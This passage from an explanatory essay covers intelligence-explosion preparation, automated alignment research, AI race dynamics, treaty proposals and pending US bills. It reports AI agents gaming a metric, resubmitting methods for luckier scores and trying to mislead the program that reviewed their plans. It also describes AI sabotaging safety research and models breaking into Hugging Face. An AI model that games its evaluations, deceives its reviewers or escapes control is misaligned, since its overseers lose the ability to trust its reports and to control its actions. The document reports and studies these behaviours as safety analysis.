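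Their remaining reason for preparing early is that it can change who gets help from AI, and when. In March 2025 they wrote that American and British civil servants who handle sensitive material could not easily use the best AI models, although the public could. If change came ten times faster than normal, a department that took six months to approve a new model would miss what would normally be five years of change. Officials could not solve this by asking a superintelligence for advice, because they would not have access to it.

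### What they recommend

| Problem | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| A few people gain control of everything | Spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and keep the best AI available to many parties |
| Leaders decide badly under pressure | Build AI tools for checking arguments, forecasting and negotiating, and train officials to use them |
| An AI receives conflicting instructions | Decide beforehand what it should do if, say, a president's order may break the constitution |
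| People ignore a gradual change | Agree on a sign that the explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers |
| Digital minds have no protection | Work out which rights would help, and require that conscious machines can express a wish to leave their situation |
| A race for resources in space | Limit what countries and companies may claim, and require broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System |

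MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that machine learning researchers form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. Researchers would have to do this soon, because a strike is no threat once AI can do their jobs.

Some of these measures work against each other or against other safety measures. Putting all advanced AI development into a single project would reduce the pressure to cut corners, but would give enormous power to whoever ran it. Giving digital minds rights might reduce their reasons to seize power by force, but could also rule out some of the methods people use to align AI. For this reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn against treating any one challenge as the only one.

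The agreed sign is a good idea but would be hard to apply. Even with staff inside Anthropic, METR could give only a wide range for how much faster the models were improving. Two governments that distrust each other would probably find it even harder to agree on whether AI was doing 45 or 55 per cent of the research.

### Leaving safety research to machines

Alignment is the problem people are most tempted to leave for later. Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, and *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* points out that the problem may need a lot of work quickly, while human researchers are slow and few. AI systems somewhat weaker than superintelligence could do that work, if they are good at it and people can trust the results.

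In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), two of them working with Anthropic, tested how well AI agents can correct known faults in a model. They chose ten common faults, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken opinion, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small open model. An agent would read earlier research, write a short paper describing its method before seeing any results, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and send it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read each other's results and continued for up to 48 hours.

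A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined three to five such tests with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that closed 90, 90 and 5 per cent of the gap on three tests would score 34 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 62. They also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

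The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw, and the methods Chen and colleagues selected worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compares the agents with 28 people who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. These researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and it took them 6.4 hours on average to get there. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for the researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Starting the agents with a human idea made no difference to their performance.

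Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The humans had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents could test a method, see what went wrong and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods each had a score that was typically off by three points, the luckiest would look about eight points too good. An error of that size is far too small to explain the gap on deception, but the human researchers might have closed much of that gap if they could have run their own experiments.

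Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model could align one more capable than itself, which is closer to what deferral would require. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through only part of its safety training. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. But the two models are only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model could align one far more capable than itself.

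The study's main limitation is that all ten faults already have good tests. The same limitation applies to an earlier success that Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes, in which agents closed 97 per cent of the gap to a model trained on correct answers, at a cost of about $18,000. If nobody can measure a fault, an agent has no score to improve. Some faults may also show up only when a model works on its own for days, which would make each attempt slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that safety will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

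Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the cheats became a reported result, though the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. People can miss this kind of cheating. In one case in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a researcher who knew the task very well didn't notice that an AI worker had spent part of its time gaming the metric.

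### Judging research that no test can score

Much safety research has no score to improve, so somebody has to decide, for instance, whether a proposed way of detecting hidden goals is worth six months of work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models make such decisions. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to rate them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and rate them again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers felt strongly confident and one proposal scored at least two points higher on a five-point scale.

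Other researchers' ratings agreed with these choices an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. This difference compounds when choosing among many proposals takes several rounds. Suppose a company picks one of eight proposals in a three-round knockout, and the judge is equally reliable in each round. A judge who is right 77 per cent of the time would pick the best proposal in 46 per cent of knockouts, compared with only 22 per cent for a judge who is right 60 per cent of the time.

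With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. The comparison also favours people, because the researchers discussed the proposals with each other and the models had no one to discuss them with. Before those discussions, the researchers agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time. A reader who commented on *TASTE* questioned its conclusion for this reason, and one of the paper's authors accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The test also measures agreement with researchers, who could be wrong about which proposals would work.

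Baig and colleagues thought future models could close the gap, partly because Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. Judgement about safety research therefore doesn't seem to improve automatically with other abilities. This would be an unwelcome example of Chalmers's correlation obstacles, because it could hold back safety research without stopping the intelligence explosion.

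The weakness may not be limited to safety. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four research areas with what human researchers later published. The models often found the right topics but rarely the specific approaches that people chose. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI marked the AI proposals down most on their chance of success.

Poor judgement is especially dangerous when nobody notices it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways automated safety research could fail. The AI systems doing the research might sabotage it. They might find no solution, in which case people would at least know not to go ahead. Or, without intending to deceive anyone, they might produce convincing research that contains a serious mistake neither they nor the people checking it can see. People would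 then build the next system in the false belief that it was safe.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests reducing this danger by having machines first do research that experiments can check, then using that research to improve the methods for judging everything else. For example, researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether a new method finds it. This order of work is sensible, although such an experiment tests a method only on goals that somebody thought to plant.

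It also suggests that people can help now by building tests, which is a better use of their time than competing with the agents to pass them. Once a fault has a good test, agents can work on it for $4 an hour. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue, more generally, that good data and well-defined questions let AI start on a problem sooner, and that a few months could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion.

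### If an explosion is unlikely

A sceptic can accept all this and still not want to spend money on preparation. The people who would write rules for digital minds could work on existing problems instead. If Thorstad is right, an intelligence explosion is improbable and later generations will be better placed to prepare for one. There are also many other improbable disasters, and nobody can prepare for all of them.

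MacAskill and Moorhouse, who think an intelligence explosion this century is more likely than not, compare preparation to home insurance, which people have to buy before they see smoke. But insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, and nobody has such figures for intelligence explosions. Some preparations might also increase the danger, which buying insurance doesn't do. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that speeding up work on AI algorithms now could use up the easy improvements and leave less room for a sudden leap later, but someone who thinks alignment needs more time would say this makes the problem worse.

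Their better answer is that much of the preparation costs little if no explosion comes. Some of it would even pay for itself. Suppose a government can spend $10 million on a measure that has a 5 per cent chance of preventing $10 billion of harm if there is an explosion. Someone who puts the chance of an explosion at 1 per cent expects the measure to prevent $5 million of harm, and should turn it down. If it would also save $6 million in a world of slow change, the expected benefit is nearly $11 million, and the same person should pay. (A believer could reach the same result by assuming a bigger disaster, but that argument would justify almost any expense.)

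Several of the recommendations are worth following even if change is slow. Officials who can use good AI tools will make better decisions at any speed of change, and limits on who controls an automated army are worth having even if machines never become more intelligent than people. Tests for deception are useful for the chatbots that more than a billion people already use. Rules for missions to other stars do very little if change is slow, so a sceptic has a much stronger case against spending time on them.

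People who disagree about the future could still sign the same agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that limits on claiming resources in space could take effect only if an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. A government that is certain neither will happen gives up only the time spent negotiating the agreement.

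## Whether people could slow or prevent it

People could also try to stop an intelligence explosion instead of preparing for it. Chalmers considered motivational defeaters the most likely obstacle. These are either disinclination or active prevention by legal, financial or military means.

Reluctance to build such AI would prevent a singularity only if almost everyone shared it, because a single exception could be enough. Bostrom made this point by comparing people to children who each have access to a bomb's trigger. Active prevention doesn't need everyone's consent, but Chalmers doubted that it could last indefinitely. A temporary ban could still be worthwhile, because researchers could use the time to work on alignment. A ban with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year would last 20 years on average.

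At West Point, the US Army's academy, Chalmers discussed with cadets and staff whether the armed forces or another part of the government might try to prevent AI or AI+ because of the risks. The consensus was that the government wouldn't, because a ban would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first. By this reasoning, a Chinese AI+ would endanger the United States far more than an American one would.

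### The race argument

The West Point reasoning has three premises:

1. A rival will keep building whether or not we stop.
2. The result will be worse for us if the rival gets there first.
3. No agreement can reliably hold both of us back.

Heads of AI companies argue that they should keep building because others won't stop. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, recalled in an interview (Greenberg, 2026, *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*) that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had wished he could go more slowly but thought that stopping alone wouldn't help. Dario Amodei had said that he and Hassabis could probably agree to be careful, but that China wouldn't stop.

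Bourgon disputes the second premise, saying that nobody wins a race to be the first to lose control. If every builder would lose control, the builder's country doesn't matter, but it does at lower levels of risk. For example, suppose two countries each have an even chance of winning the race, and one of them gives 100 points to winning with its machine under control, 20 to living under a rival that has won, 0 to anyone losing control, and 50 to nobody building the machine.

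| Chance that the winner loses control | Stop alone | Race | An agreement that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 54 | 50 |
| 25% | 15 | 45 | 50 |
| 50% | 10 | 30 | 50 |

In this comparison, racing is always better than stopping alone, which supports the cadets' argument. But an agreement is better than racing once the risk exceeds about 17 per cent. According to Bourgon, Amodei has put the chance of things going really badly at 25 per cent.

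The agreement also has to be enforceable. At a 25 per cent risk, the country should sign only if the chance that its rival cheats and wins is below about 14 per cent. At a 50 per cent risk, it could accept a 50 per cent chance that the rival cheats and wins. So the more dangerous governments think the technology is, the weaker the inspections they can accept. An enforceable agreement would remove the third premise and also the first, because the rival would then have a reason to stop if the country did. A government that sees only a 5 per cent risk would still prefer to race, however good the inspections were.

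### Prohibition until someone shows it is safe

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The statement puts the burden of proof on the builders, but it doesn't explain how anyone would enforce the ban.

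Yudkowsky and Soares go further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want governments to halt the work worldwide, by force if necessary. If they are right, racing scores zero in the example above, and even an agreement that will probably fail is better. Their case depends on near certainty about the outcome, which few other researchers share. Bourgon's estimate of the chance of disaster varies from day to day between about 25 and 75 per cent, and he considers any figure in that range unacceptable.

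Bourgon also has a plan for enforcement, an agreement drafted by MIRI that would begin with the United States and China and then extend to their allies. People could keep using today's AI, but nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a level that companies already exceed. Inspectors would monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Owners would have to register any connected group of chips equivalent to 16 or more H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. The draft borrows measures from arms control, including the right to demand an inspection of a suspicious site.

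The plan relies on only a few companies making the equipment. Bourgon says that three companies design the chips, one in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of them, and one in the Netherlands makes the machines for producing them. Cheating with a small group of chips would also be slow. If an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But 1,000 hidden chips could do it in a month, so inspectors would have to find a site of that size quickly.

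Software progress is harder to limit. If software efficiency keeps tripling each year, then in a little over four years 10²⁴ operations will achieve what now takes 10²⁶. A company could also obey the limit on training and run millions of copies of a legal model to search for better algorithms, which is how a software intelligence explosion would work. MIRI's agreement would ban some research as well as large training runs, but enforcing the research ban would require inspectors to know what the chips were doing. Bourgon wants to build such checks into the chips. He says most of the necessary hardware exists and the main difficulty is stopping owners from tampering with it.

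The biggest obstacle is that governments don't want such an agreement. American officials rejected global governance of AI in February, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In July the UN Secretary-General called for a global system, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China moving further apart. Both countries endorsed a G20 text this year, but it is non-binding and recommends light regulation and no new agencies.

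Bourgon admits that he doesn't know how to create the political will, but he points out that leaders have changed their minds before. Ronald Reagan was depressed for two weeks after watching *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and later negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. But people had already seen what nuclear weapons did to two cities, and there has been no comparable demonstration of what superintelligence can do. Bourgon therefore suggests starting with something that both sides want and can easily check, such as a promise not to publish models with dangerous hacking abilities.

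### Slowing down while still building

The leading AI companies want to keep developing AI with safeguards, and their heads now also say the industry should slow down. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published a plan for slowing down (Choe 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*). He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic had begun one part of the plan alone, but the rest needed other companies and governments, including authoritarian ones.

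The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with his call for a slowdown. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the concerns. Even companies willing to slow down might not be free to do so together. As Bourgon understands it, competition law can treat an agreement to delay a product as a conspiracy against customers. Governments would first have to permit such an agreement.

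Supporters of continuing AI development argue that it could bring enormous benefits, including cures for diseases, and that careful companies can do more good by leading the race than by following. Anthropic has long argued that leading in AI gives it influence over policy. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the company has now used that influence to promote a weak law. This is a serious charge because a company that stays in the race to improve the rules needs to use its influence for that purpose.

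James O'Sullivan, who studies technology and culture at University College Cork, thinks the companies benefit from making superintelligence look unavoidable. He calls this "the manufacture of inevitability" in his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He argues that forecasts of human-level AI in five to twenty years are close enough to justify huge investments now but far enough away to postpone accountability. Investors and researchers join in, governments avoid rules that might hold back their own companies, and the money makes the forecast more likely to come true. Talk of a race with China makes any pause look reckless. He also argues that people are neglecting harms AI already causes, such as the surveillance of warehouse workers.

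O'Sullivan is right that building superintelligence is a choice, and Chalmers's motivational obstacle depends on people being able to choose not to build it. But a belief that is useful to a company can still be true. Bourgon adds that many of the company heads wrote about the dangers before they ran these companies, and that frightening regulators is an odd strategy for getting rich. O'Sullivan and Bourgon could still support some of the same laws. O'Sullivan would consider international limits on the most dangerous research and a requirement that developers show a system is safe before they release it.

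### Whether safety staff should leave

The race argument also applies to individual employees. Joe Benton, who resigned from an Anthropic safety team in September, said many safety researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

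One argument for leaving an AI company is O'Sullivan's claim that safety teams give rapid development moral cover. Resignations can also draw attention to a danger. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic a few days before Amodei's post, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and Choe says Coxon's departure added to the pressure on the industry. But the people who leave may be the ones most likely to notice a dangerous model and object to its release.

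A company can replace one researcher out of 40 fairly easily, but it would struggle to replace 30 at once. Benton's dilemma is therefore weaker for researchers who leave together than for one who leaves alone. The group's power, like the threat of a strike, will end once AI can do the research.

### The White House accord

The US government has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, not machines far beyond human level.

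The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies accepted in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and companies face no penalty for missing a date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

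Auditors could discover before the public that a company's progress was speeding up, as METR did at Anthropic. But METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and at the latest rate, the length of the tasks AI can manage grows by about 60 per cent in that time. The accord also gives auditors no power to stop anything, so if they found an intelligence explosion under way, they would have to persuade the company to stop it, and the company's rivals could carry on.

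### The bills before Congress

Several proposed laws would go further.

| Proposal | How it could stop a dangerous system |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government could block a model after convincing a court of an imminent danger |
| Senator John Kennedy's bill | Developers would have to build in a way to shut their systems down |
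| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill | Nobody could lawfully develop superintelligence |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July. The bill would give the government power over how AI developers use their models internally, which is important because an intelligence explosion could happen inside a company before it released anything. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew it only by showing again that the danger was imminent. The largest developers would have to employ a licensed evaluator, who would report such a danger within 72 hours of identifying it.

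However, the danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through a model helping with weapons, committing serious crimes without supervision, or escaping control. The Secretary couldn't step in just because a company's models were designing better ones every month. The Act's requirements are also weaker than those in the October 2025 statement. Developers would have to show that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which could allow a very dangerous model if the promised benefits were large enough.

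The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would let officials raise this threshold but not lower it. If software efficiency keeps tripling each year, in two years a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation models with a ninth as many operations, and the Act wouldn't cover the new model.

Anthropic's draft sets a similar level of harm. Bot Mutiny reports in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) that the draft would let companies pay their own evaluators, as long as payment didn't depend on the results. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue an order first and defend it at a hearing afterwards, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would have to win in court before it could block anything. A fast-moving system might do damage in the meantime. Hashim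 argues that this could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft after safety advocates protested.

Kennedy's shutdown mechanism would help only if somebody noticed the danger in time and the system had no copies elsewhere. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face show why a switch in one data centre might not be enough. Sanders's ban is the only one of these bills aimed at superintelligence itself. Regulators would have to decide which research leads to superintelligence before anyone has built it. Companies in other countries could also continue, so the race argument applies fully to the ban.

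None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators from both parties expected no progress on the Kennedy and Sanders bills or a third from Josh Hawley. Democratic senator Mark Warner said of Congress, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

Waiting for a small disaster to prompt action could work in a slow takeoff, where one might come years before a large disaster. In a fast takeoff, it would probably come too late. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, officials would then have 180 days to write the main rules, and companies would have a year to publish their safety plans. At the latest rate of growth, the length of tasks that AI can manage would triple by the time the rules were due and grow tenfold by the time the plans were due.
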